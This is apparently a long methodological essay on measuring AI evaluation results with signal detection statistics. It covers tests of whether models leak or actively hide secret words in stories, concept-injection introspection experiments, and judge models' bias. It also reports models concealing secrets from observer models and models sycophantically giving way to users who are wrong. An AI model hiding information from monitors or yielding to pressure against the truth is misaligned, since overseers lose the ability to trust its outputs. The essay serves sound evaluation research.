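Holtzman and West do not publish accuracy by story. GPT-5.4's scores for single target words, which range from 0% to 100%, can't replace it because each score counts only the 28 trials in which that word is the target. In another 28 trials, that word's story is the wrong answer. If the observer picks the story every time regardless of the target word, accuracy is 100% in the first set and 0% in the second, or 50% overall.

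We can estimate roughly how much accuracy would vary by chance if the stories had no connection with the secrets. The observer ran at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer each time, so suppose it ranks the stories consistently for each target word, as in the "bracket" example. The right story's accuracy is then equally likely to be 0/14, 1/14 and so on up to 14/14, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Averaging over fifteen words gives a standard error of 31/√15, or 8.0 points, so the 420 trials give about the same precision as 39 coin flips. The true standard error may be smaller, because if the observer tends to choose the same few stories for every word, its errors partly cancel.

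The table shows how many standard errors each score lies from 50% under the three assumptions. Anything below about 2 is compatible with luck.

| Score | Coin flips (2.4 points) | SD of 0.1 (5.2 points) | Random ranking (8.0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, actively hide, 8.8% | 16.9 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, don't reveal, 79.3% | 12.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, don't reveal, 70.5% | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
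| Grok 4, don't reveal, 63.9% | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, don't reveal, 41.9% | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, don't reveal, 44.6% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The 8.8% and the 79.3% survive comfortably. Grok's result is doubtful, and neither the 41.9% nor the 44.6% is good evidence of leakage on its own. Holtzman and West also corrected for multiple comparisons, but this allows for the number of tests and does nothing about overlap between the trials within a test. (A note to their main table implies that Gemini's result passes the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With a p-value of 0.04, it would fail with as few as two.)

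Holtzman and West provide better evidence for GPT-5.4 elsewhere in the same work. They repeated the experiment with the fifteen random nouns and with fifteen words that the model chose itself, and the scores were 41.0% and 32.6%. The three sets average 38.5%. Even with a standard error of 8.0 points for each set, the average has a standard error of only 4.6 points, which puts it 2.5 standard errors below chance. So GPT-5.4 probably does write away from its secrets under the milder instruction. The detection score of 41.8% also points this way, but it adds much less than the repeats because it comes from the original fifteen secret-bearing stories rather than new ones.

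### Clustered errors, resampling and mixed models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made the general argument for language-model benchmarks, where several questions often concern the same passage. The remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for each pair of answers in the same group. The term is positive when both answers score above the average or both score below it, so the standard error increases when answers in a group tend to succeed or fail together. On the reading test DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements these methods for evaluation results.

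In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect directly by drawing many small tests from a large pool of maths problems. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when a test's 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals on the ten-template tests contained the pool's true score only 51% of the time.

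The size of the error depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy generalised beyond it. In the secret-word study, benchmark accuracy would be the observer's accuracy on these fifteen stories. Its error is close to zero, because a repeat at temperature 0 would give nearly the same answers. Generalised accuracy would cover stories the writer has yet to produce, and its error may be 5 to 8 points. The binomial error of 2.4 points is not the right figure for either kind of accuracy.

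An evaluator who has the individual answers can estimate the second kind of error by *bootstrapping* over stories. A program draws fifteen stories at random from the fifteen, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes accuracy from the trials between different stories in the draw, counting a trial more than once if its stories were drawn repeatedly. The program repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies is the interval. Drawing trials instead of stories would reproduce the binomial error.

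Fifteen is a small number for this method. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals from bootstrapping over templates contained the true score 93% of the time with twenty templates and 85% with ten. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated grouped questions and found that both clustered and bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups achieved its target coverage.

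A *mixed-effects probit model* goes further and estimates the differences between stories along with d'. It extends the earlier formula for position bias:

P(correct) = Φ[(d' + sᵢ + tⱼ)/√2 ± b]

Here sᵢ is how much more story *i* reveals about its own word than the average story does, and tⱼ is how much easier than average it is to reject story *j* when it is the wrong answer. The sign before *b* again depends on which story comes first. The model treats s and t as draws from normal distributions and estimates their spread.

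Differences between stories affect the size of d' as well as its error, because averaging over them pulls accuracy towards 50%. If d' is 1.60 for a typical pair and s + t has a standard deviation of 1.5, overall accuracy is 78%, which the usual formula converts to a d' of 1.10. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend this family of models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, partly because the models can be used to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. But fifteen stories give only a rough estimate of the spread, and a normal distribution would fit badly if the words fell into two groups that leak in opposite directions.

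An analysis should at least name the unit it treats as independent. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,551 judgments by language models acting as reviewers, but they concern only 19 tasks, and the analysis treats the task as its unit.

### What a score of 50% leaves open

Suppose an observer scores exactly 50% on 420 independent trials. The 95% interval reaches 54.8%, which corresponds to a d' of 0.17, so a small amount of leakage remains possible. If the trials come from fifteen stories and the standard error is 8.0 points, the interval reaches 65.6%, which corresponds to a d' of 0.57. That is more than the 0.50 measured for Grok, which Holtzman and West count as a leaking model.

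DeepSeek's 47.5% under *actively hide* is the study's closest result to successful concealment. The published count of 199 correct answers in 419 gives a binomial p-value of about 0.33. With the larger standard error, the interval runs from 32% to 63%, or from a d' of −0.67 to 0.47. DeepSeek may have hidden its words well, or it may leak moderately, with accuracy either above or below 50%.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to support a claim that an effect is negligible. No experiment can show that leakage is exactly zero, but an experiment can rule out leakage large enough to matter. The evaluator chooses a margin, the *smallest effect size of interest*, then runs two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of one is that the effect is at or above the margin, and that of the other is that the effect is at or below minus the margin. If both tests reject their null hypotheses at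 the 5% level, the effect is *equivalent* to zero for practical purposes. This happens when the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

A claim of no leakage requires both the upper and lower tests. Evaluators may be tempted to run only the upper test, since high accuracy is the obvious danger, but GPT-5.4's 8.8% would pass that test easily.

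### Choosing the margin

For the chatbot with the half-price phone, the shop could base the margin on what a reader might do with the information. Suppose it will tolerate a reader who judges single replies with up to 55% accuracy. That accuracy corresponds to a d' of 0.25, or 57% correct in forced choice, so the margin is 7 percentage points either side of 50%. The shop would need a smaller margin if a reader could pool many replies.

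When the evaluator chooses the margin matters as much as its size. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises researchers to fix and justify the margin before they see the data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a five-point margin to compare eight similar models and justified it by the gap of 30 to 48 points to the next group. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none came with a numerical margin set in advance.

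When there is no practical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. This is a poor rule for leakage, because a laboratory that wrote fewer stories would get a more lenient standard. The other common practice is to calculate the narrowest margin that the data would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this margin an "exclusion bound", which seems the right name because the experiment ruled out leakage larger than that, and readers can decide whether a smaller amount would matter.

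### How many stories a claim of no leakage needs

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For the usual 5% test, Miller's formula gives 80% power when the effect is at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which is 22 points when the standard error is 8.0 points. An experiment on fifteen stories would therefore detect leakage reliably only if the true accuracy were about 72% or more, or 28% or less.

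Equivalence tests need slightly more data. If the true leakage is zero, 80% power requires a margin of 2.93 standard errors (1.645 + 1.28), because the result must pass both one-sided tests. Singh's planning tables use 1.645 + 0.84, which gives 60% power rather than the stated 80%.

A margin of 7 points thus requires a standard error of 2.4 points, and 420 independent trials would be almost exactly enough. To find the number of stories when trials overlap, we can split the variance as Miller does for benchmark questions, into a part that comes from the choice of item and a part that shrinks with repeated measurement. If each word's story is compared with K others, and the stories reveal nothing, the variance of one word's score is

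1/12 + 1/(6K)

and the variance of the overall score is this divided by the number of words. With K = 1, the shop would need about 440 words with a story for each. With K = 4 it would need about 220, and with K = 14 about 165. Reusing stories is worthwhile when stories cost more than judgments, but the saving runs out quickly because the 1/12 never shrinks.

### Positive controls

An observer that cannot read the stories properly will also score 50%, and enough trials will make that estimate very precise. A *positive control* checks that the test detects leakage when the evaluator knows it exists. Holtzman and West's *not suppressed* condition is a positive control. Four of the five writers scored 97% to 100% in it, so the observers could match words to stories when nothing stopped the writer from using the word's theme.

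Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined an equivalence test with two positive controls. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight openly available models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs on two of the models, the AUC was about 0.5007, and the test ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points. One control, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity, detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other, so there was something to report. The other, a model trained to report such alterations, made no errors on 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs. Its published d' of 5.15 is what the log-linear correction gives for a perfect score on that many trials, but the result shows that the procedure can register a correct report.

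Even this null result has limits. Ferrara dropped pairs with unreadable answers, and counting those answers as no evidence of a change moved d' from 0.004 to −0.12. The interval around 0.004 accounts for sampling error but not for choices like this one. The result also applies only to the yes-or-no answers. One model answered "no" every time, but its confidence ratings were lower when its activity had been altered, giving an AUC of 0.647.

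Both studies used strong positive controls, but an observer that detects a d' of 3.3 in GPT-5.4's unsuppressed stories may still miss a d' of 0.25. A weaker control is easy to make from the same material by using unsuppressed stories for one pair in seven and, for the rest, stories written without any secret, with the words assigned at random. The observer should score 99% on the first group and 50% on the others, or 57% overall, which is the edge of the shop's margin. If the analysis leads to the conclusion that this mixture is free of leakage, it cannot support the same conclusion about the real stories.

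## Yes-no and forced-choice tests of altered internal states

In the story experiments, the hidden state was a word in the prompt. Researchers can also create a hidden state inside the model by altering its internal activity, then ask the model whether anything has changed, as Ferrara did. A model may answer correctly because it detects the change or because the change makes it more inclined to say yes, but many researchers call a correct answer *introspection*.

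### How researchers inject a concept

A language model reads text as *tokens* (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*. *Concept injection* changes these numbers in four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a *concept vector* for bread.
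3. Start a new run with a different prompt. At the same layer, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations of some of the tokens.
4. Let the later layers carry on from the altered numbers, and record the model's answer.

The prompt is identical with and without the injection, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the vector.

### Lindsey's yes-no test

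In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of injection trials. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other production models did worse. None of the nine reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

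If the 20% represents ten of Lindsey's 50 concepts, the log-linear correction gives Opus 4.1 a moderate d' of 1.76 and a very strict criterion of 1.70.

Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which get the same initial training, followed by training that discourages refusals. Some often reported thoughts when there were none. For three variants (Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3), the true-positive rate was still well above the false-positive rate. Models with only the initial training had fairly high false-positive rates and a net score no better than zero.

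That net score is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, but a true positive requires the model to name the right concept, while any yes on a control trial counts as a false positive. A model that said yes to 60% of injections and 40% of controls would be distinguishing between them, but if it named the right concept on only 10% of injections, its net score would be −30 points.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, scored detection separately from naming. The base model of Gemma 3 27B, which had only pretraining, said yes to 42.3% of controls and 39.5% to 41.7% of injections at all but the highest strength. Its d' at those strengths was therefore about zero, so Lindsey's conclusion about such models holds here even when hits and false alarms are scored the same way.

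Macar and colleagues also removed a direction associated with refusing requests from the finished Gemma model's activations. The hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They describe this as evidence that the model had more introspective ability than it normally showed, but a looser criterion could explain the whole change. The rates after removal give a d' of 1.81. The original hit rate would give the same d' if the true false-alarm rate had been about 1 in 850, and a model with that rate would produce no false alarms in 100 control trials 89% of the time.

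The prompt also affects the criterion. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. That gives a d' of 0.64 and shows that the model's perfect record on control trials depended on the prompt's wording. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to recognise AI-written texts and raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models gave a mixture of answers under every condition, while d' shifted reliably in only three.

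### A shift toward yes

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a yes-no test on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They injected a concept into a sentence such as "The door opens slowly" and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They recorded the model's *logits*, the scores it uses to choose its next token. The YES logit minus the NO logit is the logarithm of the odds of yes against no.

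Without an injection, this difference was −3.96, or odds of about 52 to 1 for no. Hahami and colleagues subtracted that baseline before scoring the answers, and the best of their 40 combinations of layer and strength then reached 97.3% accuracy. But the injection had raised the difference by only 3.19, to −0.77, so on average the model still favoured no by about 2 to 1. Its actual answers would have shown far fewer detections than the 97.3% suggests.

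They then injected the same vectors while asking factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The logit difference rose by 3.22, almost exactly as much. Across the 40 combinations, the rises for the two kinds of question differed by only 0.01 logits on average and had a correlation of 0.999. The small average difference is stronger evidence that the rises match than the correlation is, because the correlation could be just as high if one rise were always twice the other.

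The output reveals the hidden state here, since there is a large difference between the logits with and without the injection. But the same difference appears when the question is about breathing underwater, so it is not evidence that the model detected a thought.

Using d' instead of accuracy doesn't solve this problem. d' is independent of the criterion only if the criterion is the same on both kinds of trial, and here the injection itself moves it. Suppose a model detects nothing, and says yes when random internal evidence exceeds a cut-off *k*. If every injection makes it readier to say yes by an amount *u*, then

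H = Φ(u − k)

F = Φ(−k)

z(H) − z(F) = u

With a *k* of 1.64 and a *u* of 1.5, the model says yes to 5% of controls and 44% of injections. The formula then gives a d' of 1.5, even though the model has no ability to detect injections. If the model had some real ability, the formula would add *u* to its true d'. An experiment that reports d' therefore still needs a control question.

### Choosing among ten sentences

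Hahami and colleagues also gave the model ten sentences, altered one and asked which it was. Yes is not one of the answers here, so a uniform shift toward yes cannot help. If the injection adds *u* to the evidence for every sentence, *u* cancels when the model compares any two of them:

(x₁ + u) − (x₂ + u) = x₁ − x₂

The model picked the right sentence 88% of the time at the best layer and strength, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second task, it picked which of two sentences had the stronger injection and was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

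For *m* alternatives, the conversion to d' is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If the altered sentence has evidence *x*, each unaltered sentence has weaker evidence with probability Φ(x), and all *m* − 1 of them do with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). The integral averages this over the values that *x* can take. With two alternatives it simplifies to the familiar Φ(d'/√2). With more, a computer has to find the d' that gives the observed accuracy.

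| Task | Layer | Injection strength | Correct | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the altered sentence among ten | 2 | 5 | 88% | 2.86 |
| Find the altered sentence among ten | 3 | 5 | 76% | 2.30 |
| Find the altered sentence among ten | 4 | 8 | 65% | 1.92 |
| Pick the stronger of two injections | 3 | 7 against 3 | 83% | 1.35 |
| Pick the stronger of two injections | 3 | 6 against 2 | 73% | 0.87 |

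For the same percentage correct, d' is much higher when there are more alternatives. A score of 88% means a d' of 1.66 with two sentences, 2.47 with five and 2.86 with ten. A follow-up paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), found that a Llama model of the same size reached about 88% with five sentences. Its d' is lower than in the earlier study, even though the percentages match.

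The d' of 2.86 measures how well the model separates an altered sentence from unaltered ones, while the d' of 1.35 measures how well it separates one strength from another. In the strength task, both pairs in the table differ by four units but have quite different d' values, so evidence does not grow in proportion to strength.

These results come from favourable settings. In the first study, accuracy fell to chance or below when the injection came at layer 11 or later. In the follow-up, the Llama model averaged 16.8% with ten sentences across all layers and strengths tested, although its best setting reached 100%. If every setting had produced that average, d' would be about 0.36.

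Both studies moved the injection through every sentence position, so a preference for one position could not create a high score. But an injection might still create one by making the model favour the altered sentence in answer to almost any question, perhaps because the sentence now seems odd or important. This bias doesn't cancel, because it affects only the altered sentence. To test for it, researchers can keep the injection and ask a different question about the ten sentences, such as which one is the saddest. If the model still picks the altered sentence, its success is not specific to detecting injected thoughts.

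### Later tests of the yes bias

Lindsey had already checked for a general yes bias by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated factual questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. But *Introspection or entropy?*, an online analysis of 14 open models, points out that counting answers can miss a large shift in logits. If the YES logit starts 10 below the NO logit, raising it by 3.2 takes the probability of yes from 0.005% to 0.1%, and the model still answers no. If it starts only 2 below, the same rise takes the probability from 12% to 77%. Lindsey's questions probably resemble the first case, so his control does not rule out a shift like the one Hahami and colleagues found.

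The same analysis suggests that the apparent bias toward yes may be a loss of confidence in either answer. In many cases, the injection pulled the yes and no logits closer together, and some models became less sure that the Earth is round. After subtracting the shift on factual questions, the average effect on the detection question was close to zero (0.013 logits), but the effect on individual models ranged from −2.83 to +4.14, so the average describes individual models poorly.

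In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier part of the conversation, then removed it before asking the question. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through stored activations, which made an ongoing bias less likely. With a plain prompt, the probability of yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, a d' of about 0.13. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier internal states, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%, a d' of 2.15. The document did more than loosen the criterion, which would have raised both probabilities without changing d'.

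The control questions rule out a uniform shift toward yes. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% on the detection question is about 4.4 logits, and a shift that large would raise a 50% chance of yes to almost 99%. On control questions that start near 50%, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the chance of yes changed by at most eight points. This does not exclude the other possibility, that injections pull the yes and no logits together, because those logits are already equal when the chance of yes is 50%. On questions about common misconceptions, the chance of yes changed by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it changed more than on the detection question. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, however, so a general disturbance is not enough to produce the result.

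Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls much closer to the real question. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Under injection, neither model said yes to many ordinary questions whose answer was clearly no. But when the models were told about an experiment on some *other* model and asked whether that model had an injected thought, at many layers they said yes as often as when asked about themselves. They had no evidence about the other model, so their reports about themselves at those layers are hard to trust.

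At layer 30, which gave Qwen its highest detection rate, the first-person question did better than the controls. Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent trials, averaged over five strengths. At the highest strength, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time, and said in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. If the model was equally reluctant to say yes to all three questions without an injection, the detection question had an advantage over the question about hands of

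z(0.539) − z(0.29) = 0.65

and an advantage over the cow question of 1.08. The detection rate at the highest strength alone might give somewhat different figures. But they are far below the d' of 2.24 that comes from comparing the 53.9% with ordinary controls, so much of that d' may come from a tendency to accept strange claims in this sort of experiment.

The evidence from Gemma 3 27B is harder to explain as a bias. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. If detection depended on a single direction that made yes more likely, reversing the vector would make no more likely. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported a thought for both directions.

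Lederman and Mahowald also found that detecting an injection and naming it are different abilities. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama detected 31.7% of injections at its best layer but named only 12.9% correctly. Counting only correctly named injections as hits, as Lindsey did, would lower Llama's d' from 1.86 to 1.20.

### When there are no false alarms

Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama, but only 30 control trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama. Neither model gave a false alarm, so after the log-linear correction their d' values depend heavily on the number of controls. The table shows the d' values that the two best detection rates would give with more controls and still no false alarms.

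| Controls, with no false alarms | Corrected false-alarm rate | d' for Qwen (53.9% hits) | d' for Llama (31.7% hits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6% | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 1.0% | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.68 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 3.39 | 2.81 |

With the controls actually run, Qwen's d' is 2.24 and Llama's is 1.86, a difference of 0.38. With equal numbers of controls, the difference would be 0.57, so the extra controls for Llama reduce the measured difference by a third.

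Even the 0.57 gap in d' may not reflect a difference in sensitivity. When both models have no false alarms and the same number of controls, the one with the higher hit rate always gets the higher d'. Llama might be just as sensitive as Qwen but use a stricter criterion, with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Fifty controls are too few to distinguish those rates.

A lower limit on d' is more informative than the corrected value. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 9.5% would produce no false alarms in 30 controls 5% of the time, so 9.5% is a reasonable upper limit for Qwen's rate. The corresponding limit for Llama, which had 50 controls, is 5.8%. With the hit rates, these limits give a d' of at least 1.41 for Qwen and at least 1.09 for Llama. These lower limits account for the small number of controls, but not for any shift toward answering yes caused by the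 injection.

The obvious remedy is more control trials, which are no harder to run than injection trials. Researchers with access to the logits can also read the probability of yes directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this and could distinguish 0.2% from 0.8%. Estimating such rates from sampled answers would have required thousands of controls.

### What forced choice leaves out

A forced-choice test assumes that there is something to find. Hahami and colleagues started the model's reply with a statement that it detected an injected thought in a sentence, and the model supplied only the sentence's number. It could not answer that nothing had changed. Its 88% score is therefore compatible with almost any behaviour on a test where it is free to answer no.

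A model with a forced-choice score of 88% could have very different alarm rates, depending on its cut-off. If it raised an alarm whenever the evidence for any of the ten sentences exceeded a cut-off of 2, then with a d' of 2.86 it would raise an alarm on 84% of altered texts and 21% of unaltered ones. With a cut-off of 3, it would do so on 45% and 1.3%, and with a high enough cut-off it would never raise an alarm. If only one text in 1,000 were altered, even the cut-off of 3 would produce about 30 false alarms for each correct one. A developer who wanted a model to monitor itself would need to know these rates, which can't be calculated from a forced-choice score alone.

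Victor Godet, a physicist who proposed the sentence test in *Introspection via localization* (2025), sees an advantage in removing the option to say no. He argues that to answer Lindsey's question correctly, a model must be able to detect the injection and willing to report it, while finding the altered sentence requires only the ability. In signal detection terms, an unwilling model may have the same d' as a willing one but a criterion so strict that it rarely says yes.

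Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found some support for this inside three open models. They offered ten positions and a "none" option, and looked for *attention heads* (components that move information between tokens) that affected the answer. A group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which one. Resetting those 32 heads to their values from an unaltered run suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried information about the position.

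The "none" option also let Zou and colleagues measure false alarms in the same test. With the positions labelled by digits in order, Llama-3.1-8B found the altered position 72% of the time and correctly answered "none" on 70% of unaltered runs. When they shuffled the digits, those figures fell to 36% and 13%. The 36% is well above the 10% expected from guessing and would look like moderate success in a test without a "none" option, but the model also reported an injection on 87% of unaltered runs. There seem to have been only 30 unaltered runs for each set of labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a rise from 9 false alarms to 26 is too large to be luck.

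Zou and colleagues counted "none" as a wrong position, so a model biased toward answering "none" gets a low location score even if it can locate the injection. The test should also ask for a best guess at the position after a "none" answer, which would measure the ability to locate an injection separately from the ability to detect one.

False-alarm rates also depend on what the unaltered runs contain. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B gave very few false alarms on ordinary controls, but often reported an injected thought on these trials. They still failed to distinguish injection from prompting when given a third option, that the text had manipulated them. Llama tended to answer that its activations had changed, and Qwen that nothing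 had happened. Lindsey's controls all used a single ordinary prompt, so 100 trials without a false alarm are weak evidence of how often a model would report an injection while reading the strange instructions, role-play and hostile messages that users send it.

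## Bias in language models that judge other models' work

Many leakage tests use a second language model as the observer because it can read thousands of texts quickly and cheaply. In a yes-no test, how readily that model answers yes affects the result. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that models checking other models' answers often approve most of the correct ones but also many of the wrong ones. It calls this "agreeableness bias" and finds that ordinary voting among several judges is not enough to remove it. Chen and colleagues found models with the opposite fault, rejecting good work, and showed that the way the work is presented can make this fault much worse.

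### An audit of restaurant recommendations

In the experiment, five models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations. A typical request was for a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. Each model received the candidate restaurants, excerpts from Yelp reviews and the assistant's choice, then accepted or rejected that choice. Each of the 19 requests had one recommendation that met every requirement and one that failed exactly one. The input always included the review that exposed the error.

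Chen and colleagues varied how much checking the assistant claimed to have done. It gave no account of its work, a four-step summary, a seven-step walk through the requirements, or the same seven steps plus a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. Bad recommendations broke that requirement. The observers caught 99.3% to 100% of the errors despite these claims, but some of them rejected good recommendations more often.

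| Observer | False alarms, no account | False alarms, fullest account | The same, with reviews labelled by restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% to 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% to 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% to 30% |

Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels. About 60% of the false rejections without labels included the complaint that the observer could not tell which restaurant a review described. The labels eliminated that complaint, but false alarms still rose with the amount of claimed checking. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the observer treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

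### What happens to d' when there are no misses

Chen and colleagues conclude that the observers' sensitivity stayed the same and "the entire accuracy drop is the criterion sliding". This can be checked against their figures. Each combination of model, account and labelling has 57 bad recommendations and 57 good ones (19 requests, three runs each). The misses and d' values below are calculated from the published criteria and false-alarm rates, using the log-linear correction.

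| Observer (no labels) | Account | Misses out of 57 | False alarms | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | 0 | 58% | −1.29 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Fullest | 0 | 96% | −2.05 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 3 | 37% | −0.61 | 1.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Fullest | 0 | 58% | −1.29 | 2.19 |

Gemma's figures fit a criterion shift, since hits and false alarms both rose and d' changed little. Qwen's computed d' fell by more than two thirds. Qwen had no misses to begin with, so only its false-alarm rate could rise. With H fixed, any rise in z(F) lowers d' by the same amount and c by half that amount. Qwen's z(F) rose by 1.52, so d' fell by 1.52 and c by 0.76. Because the rise in false alarms produced both changes, the fall in c is not evidence that the criterion moved instead of the sensitivity.

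Qwen may still have kept its sensitivity, but 57 trials without a miss are too few to tell. Keeping d' at 2.19 with 96% false alarms would require a hit rate of about 99.995%, or one miss in 20,000. The same 57 trials are also compatible with a true miss rate of 5%, in which case Qwen would reject 95% of bad recommendations and 96% of good ones, and d' would be about zero.

The pooled figures have the same weakness. Across all five models without labels, d' went from 2.42 with no account to 2.66 with the seven-step account, so sensitivity appears steady, but this depends on four misses. The models missed four of 285 bad recommendations in the first condition and none in the second. With four misses in the second condition too, d' would have fallen to 1.90.

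None of this changes the practical finding that a detailed account can make an observer reject far more good work. Chen and colleagues calculate that with equal numbers of good and bad items, the seven-step account is worth having only if a missed error is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. That figure is rough because it depends on the same four misses.

### Hits for the right reason

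An observer that rejects everything has a perfect hit rate, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether each correct rejection named the requirement that the restaurant broke. 98.1% did, and this rate barely changed across the four accounts. This is better evidence than the hit rate that the observers had found the error, and it counts against the idea that Qwen's sensitivity vanished.

It is not conclusive, though, because the observer saw the same reviews with both the good and the bad recommendation. Each review had a tag giving its topic and whether it was negative. An observer could reject every recommendation, cite the negative review about prices, and name the right requirement whenever a bad recommendation was too expensive, without working out which restaurant the review was about.

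The remedy is to count how often the observer gives the same reason for rejecting overpriced recommendations and good alternatives. Suppose an observer rejects 98% of overpriced recommendations because of the price, and 60% of the good alternatives for the same stated reason. The d' for "rejects because of the price" is 2.05 − 0.25, or 1.80. If the observer almost never gives that reason for the good alternatives, d' is much higher.

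Leakage tests can use the same method. An observer that labels a phone reply as coming from a chatbot with a hidden note should also name the note's topic. If the answer is "an upcoming sale", the evaluator needs to know how often the observer gives that answer for replies written without a note.

### Harder items and graded answers

With harder items, the hit rate could have risen. Suppose the errors were subtle enough that Qwen caught 80% of them without an account and wrongly rejected 30% of the good recommendations, for a d' of 1.37. If adding the account shifted only the criterion, by 0.76, hits would rise to 95% and false alarms to 59%. If the account instead only made good recommendations look worse, false alarms would rise but hits would stay at 80%. The experiment would need more than 19 requests to tell 80% from 95% reliably, since repeated runs on one request are not independent.

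Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, recommends making forced-choice items hard enough that models answer 70% to 85% of them correctly. Two of the models in that study scored 94.5% and 97.5% on a four-option test. At accuracies that high, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in d'.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) shows what a criterion shift looks like when hits are well below the ceiling. The experiment measured how often a model gave way to a user who disagreed with it, both when the user was right (a hit) and when the user was wrong (a false alarm). These are the results for GPT-6 Luna Pro:

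| Kind of pressure | Gave way, user right | Gave way, user wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or identity-based | 39.5% | 2.8% | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| Appeal to authority | 55.5% | 5.3% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| Citation | 69.7% | 14.0% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| Persistence | 82.8% | 21.3% | 1.72 | −0.07 |

Both rates rise together, and c falls by 1.15 while d' hardly changes. The 95% intervals for d' extend 0.3 to 0.5 on either side, so moderate differences in sensitivity remain possible, but not one as large as the drop in Qwen's computed d'. A fifth, neutral condition has a floor problem rather than a ceiling problem, because the model gave way only 4.8% and 0.7% of the time. Its d' of 0.69 has an interval from 0.12 to 1.30.

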